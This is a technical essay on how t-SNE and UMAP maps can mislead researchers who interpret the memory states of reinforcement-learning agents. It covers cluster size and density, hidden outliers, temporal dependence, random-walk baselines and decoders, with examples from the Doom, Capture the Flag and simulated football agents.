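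The area of a group depends more on how many dots it contains than on how varied the states are. t-SNE uses the same perplexity for every state, so neighbouring dots tend to end up similarly spaced, and a group with more dots takes up more room. In a recording of an agent, each dot is one time step. An agent that waits at a closed door for 2,000 steps, with its memory hardly changing, can therefore produce a larger group than one that spends 400 steps trying 20 ways around an obstacle. A large group is better evidence that a behaviour took a long time than that it was varied.

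Comparing the density of dots has similar problems. Chari and Pachter examined maps that biologists use to compare cells from two experimental conditions. A population of cells seemed to be present in only one condition, but the difference disappeared with a different number of neighbours. The same could happen if a researcher put an agent's memory states from before and after further training on one map and looked for regions that had filled up or emptied.

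Participants in the study by Xia and colleagues also had to pick the densest cluster, and they did even worse at this than at judging distances. Average precision was 29%. The best method, a linear variant of t-SNE, reached 41%, and PCA reached 34%, so switching to a PCA plot would not have helped much.

### Methods that keep more of the distances

Several newer methods try to preserve what t-SNE loses. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, suggest densMAP for work in which both close neighbours and density matter. It is a version of UMAP by Narayan, Berger and Cho, who also made a version of t-SNE called den-SNE. Both compute a local radius for each point, which in den-SNE is the average squared distance to its neighbours, weighted by affinity:

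$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j p_{ij}\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{\sum_j p_{ij}}$$

Density-preserving methods such as densMAP compute a radius for each point in the original data and a similar one for its dot on the map. They reward arrangements in which the logarithms of the two radii are strongly correlated, so sparse clusters get more room than dense ones. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* reports less local distortion with densMAP than with UMAP on 86,024 cells from developing worms.

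The positions that best show density are generally not the ones that best keep neighbours together, so the user has to decide how much weight to give the density term and for how much of the run to include it. *Sex- and age-specific development of ssRNA virus receptor expression*, a study of brain tissue, used den-SNE with a weight of 0.1 and included the density term in 90% of the iterations. These two settings give the user more ways to tune a map until it looks right. The density term rewards only the correct spread around each point, not correct distances between groups. TriMap, PaCMAP, UMATO and Global t-SNE aim to preserve more of the overall layout.

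No mapping method can preserve everything, and *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies the limits that apply to all of them. It treats the data as a network in which any two points either are neighbours or are not. A map of the network is exact if, for some distance $r$, it places all neighbours less than $r$ apart and all other pairs at least $r$ apart.

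Even a simple network of neighbours can be impossible to draw accurately on a flat map. Suppose an agent begins every episode in nearly the same memory state and then follows one of 20 strategies. The starting state has 20 neighbours, one for each strategy, and none of them neighbour each other. On a plane, at most five dots can be less than a distance $r$ from a central dot and at least $r$ from one another. The other 15 must be too far from the start or too close to another strategy.

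Snoeck and colleagues proved that for almost all networks of $n$ points, an exact map in ordinary Euclidean space needs at least about $n/15$ dimensions. For 10,000 memory states, that is about 666 dimensions. Fewer are enough if some overlap between neighbours and non-neighbours is acceptable, but the number typically still grows with $\log n$, even for data with pronounced clusters.

The figure of 666 may not apply to an agent's memory. In a typical network of this kind, each point has about half of all the others as neighbours, while an agent's memory states would have far fewer. The general bound is too weak to rule out a plane for sparse networks of this size, since it requires only 1.5 dimensions when each state has 90 neighbours. But the counting method behind the $n/15$ result also works for sparse networks. For 10,000 states with 90 neighbours each, it shows that a plane can exactly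 represent at most about $10^{101{,}000}$ of the more than $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks.

"Almost all" therefore refers to possible networks, not recordings of real agents. Points along a path or a loop are easy to draw on a plane, so some memories may fit quite well. Snoeck and colleagues leave open which kinds of data fit well, and what share of the neighbourhoods a map can keep when it can't keep them all.

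Maps also place points next to each other that are not neighbours in the data. Li and Mossel give a standard result that if a large number of points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any method that fits them into a disc will put nearly every point very close to another that was originally at least a fifth of the sphere's radius away.

### Isolated dots

t-SNE limits how far one point can sit from all the others, so if an agent's memory does something strange for a few steps, the map may not show how far those steps were from the rest. Bergam and colleagues measure a point's isolation as the width of the widest straight empty strip separating it from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than 1). They proved that on any map where t-SNE can come to rest, this ratio is at most about 3.27, plus a term that vanishes as the number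 of points grows. The limit is the same for all data and at every perplexity, even if the original point was a million diameters away.

t-SNE pulls a distant outlier towards the other dots because it averages affinities, which guarantees even a remote state a total affinity of at least $1/(2n)$, or 0.00005 for 10,000 states. If the other dots have a diameter of 10 units and the outlier sits 50 units beyond them, its affinities on the map add up to at most 0.000004, less than a twelfth of that minimum. After allowing for the different distances and directions of the other dots, the pull inwards is still more than eight times as strong as the push outwards, so the outlier has to move closer.

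The theorem alone still allows outliers to be easy to see, since a dot three diameters away would be obvious. The experiments are more worrying, because Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE seldom showed a ratio above 0.2 and sometimes placed the outlier among the other dots. t-SNE often puts outliers at the edge of groups, while UMAP tends to put them deep inside.

Another test used data on 284,807 card transactions, each described by 30 numbers. Of these, 492 were fraudulent, and the maps showed a sample of 5,050 transactions that included 50 of the frauds. In the original data, a flat boundary could separate any one of these frauds from all the legitimate transactions. The PCA plot kept most of the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the legitimate transactions.

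An agent's rare failures could disappear in the same way. Suppose that in five of 10,000 recorded steps, just before the agent walks off a ledge, its memory is in a state unlike those at the other steps. Like the 20 door-opening states in the earlier example, these five are too few to fill a neighbourhood at a perplexity of 30, so their neighbourhoods also include ordinary states, which pull their dots towards an ordinary group. A failure that lasts 200 steps has a better chance of forming its own group.

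A lack of isolated dots is therefore not evidence that all the agent's memory states are ordinary. A PCA plot is a useful second check, but it only shows outliers that stand out along its two directions. It is safer to compute each state's distance to its tenth nearest neighbour in the original space and replay the episodes with the largest distances. The tenth neighbour works better than the first because the five unusual states may be close to one another.

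### Two meanings of "outlier"

Jeon and colleagues seem to contradict this by rating t-SNE and UMAP as more suitable than PCA for identifying outliers. They cite the user study by Xia and colleagues as evidence, but that study had no task in which participants looked for outliers.

In the closest task, participants circled the cluster they thought a red dot belonged to. The researchers chose a dot near the boundary of its class and scored participants on how well the circled cluster matched that class. Precision was about 86% with UMAP and 85% with t-SNE, the two highest values. Every red dot belonged to some class, so "none of them" was never the right answer. Participants would score better if a method pulled a remote point into the rest of its class, but this would also hide the fact that the point was an outlier.

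*Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) distinguishes data outliers, which are clusters with only one member, from class outliers, which are items with the wrong label. The theorem and the fraud example are about data outliers. Jeon and colleagues include counting outliers in their definition of the task, but say that analysts typically use it to check class labels by finding points whose membership is uncertain. Their rating is plausible for that purpose, because checking labels depends on near neighbours. The study they cite doesn't support the rating for data outliers, and the experiments by Bergam and colleagues are evidence against it.

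Class outliers and data outliers both matter when studying an agent. A class outlier is a memory state that lies among states with a different label, such as one from a step labelled "searching" that lies among states labelled "approaching the goal". It may mean the agent has mistaken some other object for the goal, and a t-SNE map can help a researcher notice it. A data outlier is a state unlike anything else in the recording, and t-SNE is a poor tool for finding it.

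### Why these readings persist

Warnings about distances and sizes on t-SNE maps have been around for years. To find out whether researchers follow them, Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Many used these methods to judge distances or densities, and the pattern was the same among papers published after the best-known guides appeared. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method, and hardly any reported settings such as the perplexity or the random seed.

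The review may understate the problem because it counts the use of t-SNE to find outliers as correct. It also wrongly cites Xia and colleagues as showing that people judge distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA, when the results were mixed. Habits may also differ between fields. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers physics, chemistry, biology and business, found that researchers often identified clusters but seldom measured distances, compared densities or counted outliers.

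Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 researchers who use these maps. Some regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", and three used UMAP because they feared reviewers would object to a less familiar method. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations, and two had asked ChatGPT. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to try to get well-separated groups or an attractive picture, and four said they did this without understanding what the settings do.

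Eight experts on such methods gave further reasons. Five blamed the convenient, well-maintained software for t-SNE and UMAP, because alternatives are harder to find and run. Two suspected that people prefer pictures with clearly separated groups. These are small samples, and none of the interviews was about maps of agents. But someone mapping an agent's memory can use the same software and may share the preference for clear groups. If the paper leaves out the settings, even a reader with the recorded states can't reproduce the map or check whether two adjacent groups stay adjacent with another seed.

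## How the recording shapes the map: consecutive steps, episodes and situations never visited

A map depends on what was recorded, even when the paper reports every setting. In the digit and cell datasets discussed so far, each dot was a separate image or cell. The dots on a map of an agent's memory come from a few long sequences, and the agent's actions partly determined which situations those sequences contain. Both facts affect the first premise, that the recorded memory states represent the agent's behaviour.

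### Neighbours in time

The network computes each memory state from the previous one, so consecutive states are usually similar. Poličar and Zupan (2024) point out in *Uncovering Temporal Patterns in Visualizations of High-Dimensional Data* that t-SNE and UMAP typically treat data points as independent, so maps of time series can hide or misrepresent the order of events. The t-SNE formulas don't require independence, but readers can misinterpret the map if they assume it. A patch of 300 dots looks like 300 occasions on which the agent's memory was in a similar state, but it may be a single occasion that lasted 300 steps.

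How much of a state's neighbourhood is its own recent past and near future depends on how fast the memory changes. Suppose the memory drifts at random, and each step adds an independent change with an average squared length of $s^2$. In a space with many dimensions these changes are almost perpendicular to one another, so two states $k$ steps apart have a squared distance of about $ks^2$. The affinity then falls by the same factor $r$ with every step:

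$$p_{t+k|t} \propto e^{-|k|s^2/(2\sigma^2)} = r^{|k|}$$

At a perplexity of 30, the search for the width gives an $r$ of about 0.83. For a state in the middle of an episode, the 15 steps before and the 15 steps after account for 93% of its affinity. Those 30 steps are less than 6% of a 525-step episode, the longest possible for the Doom agent.

A real memory cannot drift without limit, because old content fades and the Doom agent's units stay between −1 and 1. Suppose instead that each of the 128 units keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next, with independent noise added. Two states 20 steps apart are then about as close to each other as a state is to the nearest of 10,000 unrelated states. At a perplexity of 30, roughly nine-tenths of a state's affinity still goes to steps near it in time. If the units kept only half their value, only the steps immediately before and after a state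 would be closer to it than the nearest unrelated states, and most of its effective neighbours would come from elsewhere in the recording.

Jaunet and colleagues mention that values in their agent's memory can change drastically between two steps, so neighbours on a map are not necessarily close in time. A researcher can check by counting, for each state, how many of its 30 nearest neighbours in the original space lie within 15 steps of it in the same episode. If nearly all of them do, the visible groups may be little more than stretches of an episode.

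### The Doom agent and its first goal

The study of DRLViz, the tool for inspecting the Doom agent's memory, includes an example of how part of the timeline can get labelled a goal. The agent had to gather four items in a fixed order: a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue soul-sphere. Taking one out of order killed it at once. The simulator placed the agent, the walls and the items at random at the start of each episode, and the agent could see only a 90-degree field in front of it. Jaunet and colleagues recorded 20 episodes with different layouts.

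The tool displays the memory of an episode as a heat map, with one row for each of the 128 units and one column for each time step. It also shows the agent's view, its path, the probabilities of its actions and a t-SNE map of the memory states beside the heat map. When users draw a loop around a group of dots in the t-SNE map, the tool selects the matching time steps in the heat map.

Three researchers who had built such agents tested the tool. After a ten-minute demonstration on a simpler task, each explored the recordings for 35 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and discussed the tool. All three preferred the t-SNE map to the other views because it could give insights into the agent's memory and strategies, and each used it as the starting point for exploring at least one episode. This is weak evidence that the map leads to correct insights, because the study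 did not check the experts' conclusions against a known answer, and one of the three had designed both the agent and the task and was the main collaborator on the tool.

Expert 3 began with the t-SNE map and drew a loop around a group of dots. The selected states were "consecutive steps, forming a continuous time interval". The expert replayed them and saw that the interval ran from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view. The expert interpreted the group as the agent's objective of gathering the first item.

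The group ends too early for this interpretation. A memory of the current objective should stay the same until the agent picks up the green armour, but the group ends when the agent first sees it. "Looking for the green armour" would have been a better name, and "has not seen the green armour yet" fits equally well without mentioning a goal.

The same expert was more careful with a single memory unit. It was negative until the green armour came into view and positive for the rest of the episode, so it seemed to record that the agent had seen the green armour. In a second episode, the unit started near zero. The expert noticed that the first episode had begun with the red armour in view and the second with no armour in view, and concluded that the unit recorded whether the agent had seen any armour. Because the unit stayed positive after the agent had gathered the green armour, the expert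 added that it must also record the gathering. Checking a few other episodes changed the interpretation considerably. Jaunet and colleagues do not describe a similar check for the group of dots, although their summary of the findings presents groups on the map as corresponding to the agent's objectives.

The DRLViz paper presents all such findings as hypotheses, which nobody can confirm or refute within the tool. Overall, the experts hypothesised that the agent deals with one item at a time and remembers which items it has gathered rather than where it saw the others.

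### Other explanations for the same group

Several facts about the agent's situation were constant, or nearly so, while it produced the dots in Expert 3's group. Each of them could be what holds the group together, and each predicts something different in other episodes:

| Explanation | Where to look | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is to gather the green armour | Steps after the armour comes into view and before the agent takes it | The memory stays in the group |
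| The green armour is out of view | Episodes where the agent sees the armour and then turns away | The memory returns to the group |
| The agent has not seen the green armour yet | The same episodes | The memory leaves the group and does not return |
| Little time has passed | Episodes with a search of 20 steps and of 200 steps | The group ends at about the same step in both |
| The layout of this episode | The first steps of other episodes | Their memory states lie elsewhere |

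Elapsed time is a particular problem because recurrent networks usually start every episode from the same memory state, often a vector of zeros. The first few states of all episodes therefore lie close together whatever the agent is trying to do. The task also ties the goal to elapsed time, since the items come in a fixed order and the agent can never return to an earlier goal. If a researcher coloured the dots by goal, each episode would show at most four successive bands of colour, even if the memory simply drifted away from its starting point.

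In the I-maze, the goal moves only between episodes, so each colour on those maps consists of whole episodes. If a recording had only one episode for each goal, four groups could equally well mean that the memory represents the goal or that it merely differs between episodes. To show that it represents the goal, several episodes with the same goal would have to share a group, preferably episodes that start with different views of the maze.

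### What a random walk looks like

A random walk is a useful baseline because each point is the previous point plus noise, so consecutive points are related even though the walk has no goal. In *Blessing of Dimensionality*, Morse mapped walks of 50 steps in 2, 3, 10 and 100 dimensions with UMAP and t-SNE. In two dimensions a walk crosses its own path, and UMAP produced clumps that did not show the order of the steps. In 100 dimensions only points close in time are close to each other, and both methods drew a clean line. Two separate walks in 100 dimensions gave two separate lines. Morse also mapped independent random points with UMAP, which produced a blob.

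If the two walks were two episodes of an agent, a reader would see two well-separated groups and might look for two strategies. If someone divided one walk into quarters and labelled them with the four items in the Doom task, each label would cover its own stretch of the line.

t-SNE can also cut such a line into pieces. *Pathological input to t-SNE* is a short demonstration with 2,000 evenly spaced points on a straight line, mapped at nine perplexities from 1 to 100. The data have no gaps at all, but t-SNE produced separate clusters, and so did UMAP. The t-SNE maps started from random positions, so a PCA start might have avoided some of the breaks. For an agent's memory, this means that a steady drift during a long corridor could appear as several visible groups. Each would cover an unbroken stretch of time, as Expert 3's group did, and a reader who replayed it would probably find something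 in the game that began or ended near the break.

PCA is often a sensible check on a t-SNE map, but here it has a problem of its own. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that when a random walk has many steps and even more dimensions, the share of variance along the $k$-th principal component is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

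The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, so two axes seem to capture most of the variation. The position along component $k$ at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. The first coordinate therefore moves steadily from one side to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The curve looks like a process with a beginning, a turning point in the middle and an end, even though every step was random.

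A t-SNE map that starts from PCA positions begins with the same curve. The effect is weaker for a memory that forgets. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein extended the analysis to random walks with a constant pull towards the centre. These behave like ordinary random walks at first, then wander around the centre at a roughly fixed distance. The stronger the pull, the more evenly the variance is spread over the components, and the less of the path two axes can show. An agent that retains a lot in memory over hundreds of steps, which is the sort of agent people want to map, is therefore the most likely to produce a smooth curve.

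Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's related finding that PCA of signals that are merely smooth in time yields oscillating components even when the data don't oscillate. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* gives an example from neural network research. Its author and a colleague plotted the output of a random sampling procedure on two principal components and saw a curved path. They concluded that the procedure must be drifting in some hidden direction, although other measurements indicated that it was unbiased. The author later made the same plot with a plain random walk and got similar pictures. A commenter on the post cautions that the turning points of such curves sometimes coincide with real stages of development, so a curve that a random walk could produce may still be meaningful.

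### Colours that match by chance

Colouring the dots by a variable does not solve the problem if that variable also changes slowly. Neuroscientists have had this problem with recordings from animals. In a common experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the chance of reward for each changes every few dozen trials. Researchers then look for neurons whose activity follows the value the animal has learned to expect from one action.

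Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed random walks and paired each with an unrelated session of the task. The standard statistical test classified 42% of them as representing the value of exactly one action, although the expected error rate was just under 10%. The test had also detected 42% of the simulated neurons that did represent such a value, so a positive result could not distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

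The error came from treating trials as independent. A single session gives few independent comparisons between two slowly changing quantities, so they often rise and fall together by chance. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a method that avoids this problem to real recordings in which earlier work had identified value neurons, and they could not detect any.

The Doom agent's goal changes at most three times in a successful episode, and its memory may change slowly too. Agreement between colours and groups in one episode is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the dots were independent. For example, if a unit keeps 95% of its value at each step, 525 consecutive readings give about as precise an estimate of its average as 13 independent ones.

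### Controls for time and episode

Some researchers build time into the map. *Compressing Complexity* (2026), a review of methods for simplifying dynamical systems, describes a "spaghetti effect" in ordinary UMAP maps of time series, in which paths tangle or twist unnaturally, and lists variants that take the direction of time into account. One of these is Poličar and Zupan's version of t-SNE, which connects consecutive points with arrows and adds one term to the loss function to keep arrows short and another to make nearby arrows point the same way. On artificial data with six clusters visited in a cycle, their version showed the cycle, but ordinary t-SNE did not.

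Poličar and Zupan also reassigned the arrows at random to test whether the method produces patterns that aren't in the data. Ordinary t-SNE had correctly drawn one of the data sets as a ring. With random arrows and a moderate weight on their direction, well within the range recommended for real data, the ring disappeared, but the usual scores for preserving neighbours and distances barely changed. So a time-aware map can look smoother because of the order of the steps, even when that order is unrelated to the data.

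Takagi and colleagues made a similar choice when they summarised the paths of Atari agents. They used a clustering method that requires the members of a cluster to be close in time as well as in content, because many other methods assume independent points. This suits a summary of what happened in an episode, but the time requirement means the clusters cannot show that the agent returns to the same internal state on different occasions. In their pilot study with nine participants, the summaries did not lead to significantly more correct answers than animations of the complete paths.

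Claims about goals need the opposite approach, which is to reduce the influence of time and see what remains. The simplest way is to **exclude neighbours in time**. Before computing the affinities, the researcher removes every pair of states from the same episode that are fewer than, say, 50 steps apart, and the program recalculates the widths from the remaining pairs. To choose the gap, the researcher can plot the average distance between states against the number of steps between them. The curve levels off once the memory no longer reflects its earlier content, and the gap has to be at least that long. A stricter version removes all pairs from the same episode, so that two states can attract each other directly only if they are similar and come from different episodes.

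One can run this test without a map by taking each state's 30 nearest neighbours from the other 19 episodes and counting how many have the same goal. For comparison, one can repeat the count after giving each episode the goal labels of another episode, stretched to the same length. The swapped labels are still in the right order and change just as slowly, so if the real labels match more often, the cause is something more specific than elapsed time. Shuffling the labels of individual steps would be much too easy a comparison, because it destroys the slow changes that cause the false matches, and almost any smooth sequence would pass.

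Another option is to **keep one state per episode**. If the episodes begin independently, the dots are independent too. Twenty episodes give only 20 dots, too few to run t-SNE at a perplexity of 30, so this control needs many more recordings. Two thousand episodes of the Doom task would take at most 1.05 million steps, which is feasible in a simulator.

Which state the researcher keeps from each episode also matters. If they pick a random step, states with later goals will mostly come from later steps, so elapsed time could still explain why the dots group by goal. Taking the state at step 100 of every episode rules this out, and the goals will still vary because some agents will have gathered two items by then and others none. However, this sample excludes episodes that ended before step 100, which may include the quickest failures.

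An **untrained network of the same design** shows how much structure the architecture and the situations produce without any learning. It is best to feed it the images that the trained agent saw, in the same order, and record its memory states. If it chose its own actions, it would encounter different situations, and the two maps would differ for that reason alone. Random recurrent weights still mix each image with traces of earlier ones, so the untrained memory can separate episodes, places, and early steps from late ones. If its states group by goal about as well as the trained agent's do, the grouping is no evidence that the agent has learned to represent goals.

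A difference between the two networks is harder to interpret, because training often changes how long a memory retains its content. A slower memory gives smoother lines and tidier bands whether or not it contains goals. Artificial episodes can help if they have the same lengths as the real ones and random states that change at the same speed as the trained memory. The *random_walk* function in snedata, an R package of test data, generates a basic version in which each point is the previous one plus Gaussian noise and the colour shows its position in the walk. To match an agent's memory, the researcher would have to add forgetting and colour the artificial dots with the real goal labels.

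Papers that draw no conclusions from the map seldom need all of these controls. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), which studies language models that reason in internal vectors, puts the states from all time steps into one list for t-SNE, then restores their order to draw the paths. It uses the maps only as illustrations and computes every measurement on the original vectors. This keeps t-SNE's distortions out of the measurements, but consecutive vectors are just as dependent in the original space, so the measurements still need controls for time.

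### Situations the agent never met

All of these controls work with the situations in the recording. A researcher can choose the images for testing a classifier, but has less choice over the situations an agent encounters. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023), in *VISITOR*, a tool for comparing agents, explain that the analyst fully controls only the starting situation, and that what follows depends on the policy and the environment. They add that combining a classifier's local explanations, for example over all the images of a class, can approximate a global one, but that there is no obvious way to do this for the states an agent passes through.

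Recurrent memory limits the analyst's control further. A simulator may be able to start an episode mid-game, with two items already gathered, but the agent's memory would contain no trace of gathering them. To get a memory state that matches the situation, the analyst has to let the agent play through the events that lead up to it or feed it a recorded history.

The Doom recordings cover a narrower range of situations than the agent met in training. During training the agent sometimes chose less probable actions to explore, but afterwards it always chose the most probable one. Situations that follow an unusual move are therefore likely to be rare in the recordings, though the agent may still meet them if the game changes slightly or something diverts it from its usual path.

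Expert 1 noticed a case where this could matter. In one episode the agent entered a dead end, chose "right" for almost 15 steps until it had turned around, and later entered the same dead end again. The expert suggested that as an agent gets better at the task, it meets fewer dead ends and may forget how to escape them. If so, dead ends become rarer in the recording as the agent gets worse at escaping them.

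Twenty episodes are also too few to reveal much about rare events. If a situation occurs in 5% of episodes, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 will contain it. A failure that never appears in the recording could still occur in up to 14% of episodes, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 episodes without that failure. The limit depends on the number of episodes, not the number of dots, so a map of 10,000 states from 20 episodes has the same limit as a map of 1,000.

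Duration affects how much of the map an episode takes up, just as it affects the size of a group. Suppose that 10 of the 20 episodes succeed after 200 steps, five end after 60 steps because the agent took the wrong item, and five run to the limit of 525. The two kinds of failure each make up a quarter of the episodes, but the wrong-item episodes produce only 6% of the 4,925 dots, while those that ran out of time produce 53%. A reader who judged the agent by the area of the map would think it usually ran out of time and rarely took the wrong item. Sampling the same number of states from each episode corrects this, but shows less of the long episodes.

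Researchers can widen the coverage by varying the starting positions, adding random actions, or letting another policy play the first 100 steps while the agent's network receives the images and updates its memory. They can also build situations that the normal game never produces. These recordings show what the agent does in situations it would not have reached by itself, so they should have their own colour or map to avoid distorting the picture of its ordinary behaviour.

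How much the unvisited situations matter depends on the claim. "In these 20 episodes, the memory changed when the green armour first came into view" needs no more episodes to support it. "The agent gathers one item at a time" also predicts behaviour in new layouts, and more episodes can test it on layouts from the same random generator. But if a level contained two green armours, or none, the recorded episodes would give no direct evidence of what the agent would do. It might search until time ran out, go on to the red armour, or do something that matches none of the groups on the map.

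## Whether a region stands for something the agent uses

Suppose a researcher has recorded a wide range of situations, and a visible group survives the controls for time and episode. On replaying the steps in the group, the researcher finds that the agent's teammate usually has the flag, and names the group "teammate has the flag". That name can express any of three claims:

- The dots in this region mostly come from steps at which the teammate has the flag.
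- The memory state carries the information that the teammate has the flag.
- The agent acts on this information, for instance by escorting its teammate home.

Anyone with the labels can check the first claim by counting dots. The first claim gives some support to the second, because t-SNE places the dots using only the memory states, so something in those states must correlate with the label. But it may be a different fact that tends to be true at the same time. A decoder tests the second claim more directly. The third claim is the fourth premise of the argument from map to explanation, and neither a map nor a decoder can establish it.

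### Colours chosen after the map

A match between colours and groups is independent confirmation only if the researcher chose the label before seeing the map. Suppose an unrelated but slowly changing label has a 10% chance of appearing to fit. If a researcher tries seven such labels, the chance that at least one fits is 52%, and with 20 labels it is 88%. These figures assume that the labels are independent. Labels from the same game overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it still rises with each label tried.

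Situations in a game can be labelled in many ways. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?". There are 91,390 ways to choose four of these questions and colour a map by the combined answers. Jaderberg and colleagues also sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 types of behaviour and marked the regions of three types on their map. A reader would have to see the other 29 to know whether types of behaviour generally have their own regions.

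Several labels may also fit a region equally well, as with the Doom agent's first group. An agent that has the flag is usually heading home with opponents chasing it. A reader who sees the dots coloured by only one of these facts will probably accept that fact as what the region stands for.

None of this prevents a researcher from using the map to find a label, as long as other episodes then test it.

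### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues used both a t-SNE map and decoders, which shows what each can contribute. Their agent, called FTW (For the Win), plays in teams of two on randomly generated levels and sees only the screen image from its own position. Its memory includes two LSTMs, one that updates at every step and one that updates every few steps, and an external store that the two share. The researchers ran t-SNE on the hidden vectors of the two LSTMs, leaving out the store, and coloured each dot by a combination of basic situations: who had the flags, what kind of room the agent was in, and whether it was waiting to return to the game after an opponent had tagged it. Dots of the same colour formed clear groups.

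For the decoders, they asked each of the 40 questions about five points in time, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later, which gave 200 yes-or-no features. They trained a logistic regression for each feature on 4.5 million game situations. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the memory state by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. They tested each decoder on games it had not been trained on, so that training on neighbouring steps of the same game could not inflate its accuracy.

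The agent acts 15 times a second, so 20 frames are at most 1.3 seconds. Many facts about a game stay the same for that long, so a decoder can predict their recent past values from information about the present.

One of the features, "both flags are stray", means that players have dropped both flags away from their bases. The decoder scored 91% for FTW and 70% for a simpler agent trained by self-play. Jaderberg and colleagues gave this as an example of how well FTW encodes features related to the past, so it is probably one of the larger differences among the 200 features.

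The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a decoder's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. This area is the probability that the decoder gives a higher output for a random moment when both flags are stray than for a random moment when they are not. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect decoder scores 100%.

A score of 91% therefore does not mean that the decoder is right 91% of the time. Suppose both flags are stray in 1% of steps, and the decoder's outputs follow two equally wide bell curves, one for those stray steps and one for the rest. A threshold that catches 80% of the stray steps also gives a false alarm in about 15% of the others, so only about one alarm in 19 is correct.

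Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons that track a situation. They recorded 100 games against scripted opponents and used a program to pick the single neuron and threshold that best predicted each feature. They called a neuron distinctly selective if its prediction was right in more than 97% of the 450,000 steps. FTW had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. One was active if and only if the agent's teammate had the flag. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron represented it.

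The 97% criterion is easy to meet for rare events. If something happens in 2% of steps, always answering "no" is right 98% of the time. But Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted how active the selective neurons were in each situation, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common the situation is.

The study's conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence |
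|---|---|
| The memory states form clusters for combinations of situations | The map |
| The memory contains facts such as "both flags are stray" | The decoders |
| Single neurons track some of these facts | Thresholds on single neurons, and plots of their activity |
| FTW's memory is grouped more clearly by situation than the self-play agent's | Two maps compared by eye |
| The agent uses these facts to choose its actions | No direct test |

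The decoders cannot confirm the first conclusion. Logistic regression fits a flat boundary with most of the "yes" states on one side, and such a boundary can run through the middle of a single round cloud of states. If a fact depends only on whether one unit is positive or negative, a decoder can recover it perfectly even when the states form no clusters.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested how the agent's play depended on its tagging accuracy by cancelling some of its successful tags. They did not report a similar experiment in which they changed its memory.

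### Simulated football and the raw observations

A memory state depends on the current observation as well as on the past. If two situations look different on the screen, their memory states may differ for that reason alone, and a map will then show two groups even if the agent remembers nothing. To check whether the observations explain the groups, a researcher has to run the same analysis on them.

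Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, compared t-SNE maps of agents' raw observations and LSTM memory states. The agents control human-like bodies in two-a-side matches and receive positions, velocities and joint angles instead of images. The maps used 200,000 time steps from 512 games, coloured by situation, with each step assigned to exactly one. The LSTM states grouped by situation, but the raw observations did not show similar groups.

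The difference between the maps is weak evidence by itself. Raw observations mix metres, angles and speeds, and the body has 56 controllable degrees of freedom, so distances between raw observations may mostly reflect posture. The map of raw observations could then fail to show a fact such as who is closest to the ball, even though it can be worked out from the positions.

Liu and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on both kinds of vector. For the raw observations they joined five consecutive steps, covering 150 milliseconds, so that the decoder could estimate velocities and had a short memory of its own. The results fell into three patterns:

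- **About equal.** The decoder could tell from the raw observations whether the agent itself was on the ground, and did no better with the LSTM state.
- **Better from the raw observations.** This was the case for whether the teammate had fallen. Liu and colleagues suggest that this fact may matter less to the agent's behaviour.
- **Better from the LSTM state.** Most features followed this pattern, including shooting and whether the agent or its teammate was closest to the ball.

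The third pattern could easily pass for evidence of remembering, but the network may simply have done a calculation that a linear decoder cannot do. Let $b$ be the ball's position relative to the agent, and $m$ the teammate's. The agent is closer to the ball than its teammate if

$$\|b\|^2 < \|b-m\|^2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad 2\,b^{\top}m < \|m\|^2$$

Both sides of the second inequality contain products of coordinates. A linear decoder cannot compute these products because it only adds up weighted coordinates, even though the positions fully determine the answer. A network without any memory could compute them. Liu and colleagues accurately describe the result as a sign that the agent's network makes the feature easier to access.

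A more flexible decoder on the raw observations would help to separate what the agent calculates from what it remembers. Liu and colleagues tried a small neural network decoder, but only on the LSTM state, where its results did not differ significantly from those of logistic regression for the four features they report. This shows that linear decoders miss little of what the LSTM state contains, but not how much a flexible decoder could get from the observations.

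They also noted that the states in which the agent itself had fallen formed a compact group, while those in which its teammate had fallen were more scattered, and took this to suggest that the agent behaves more predictably after its own fall. But the area of a group on a t-SNE map is a poor measure of how varied the memory states are, let alone how varied the agent's actions are. Measuring the variation in the recorded actions would test the claim directly.

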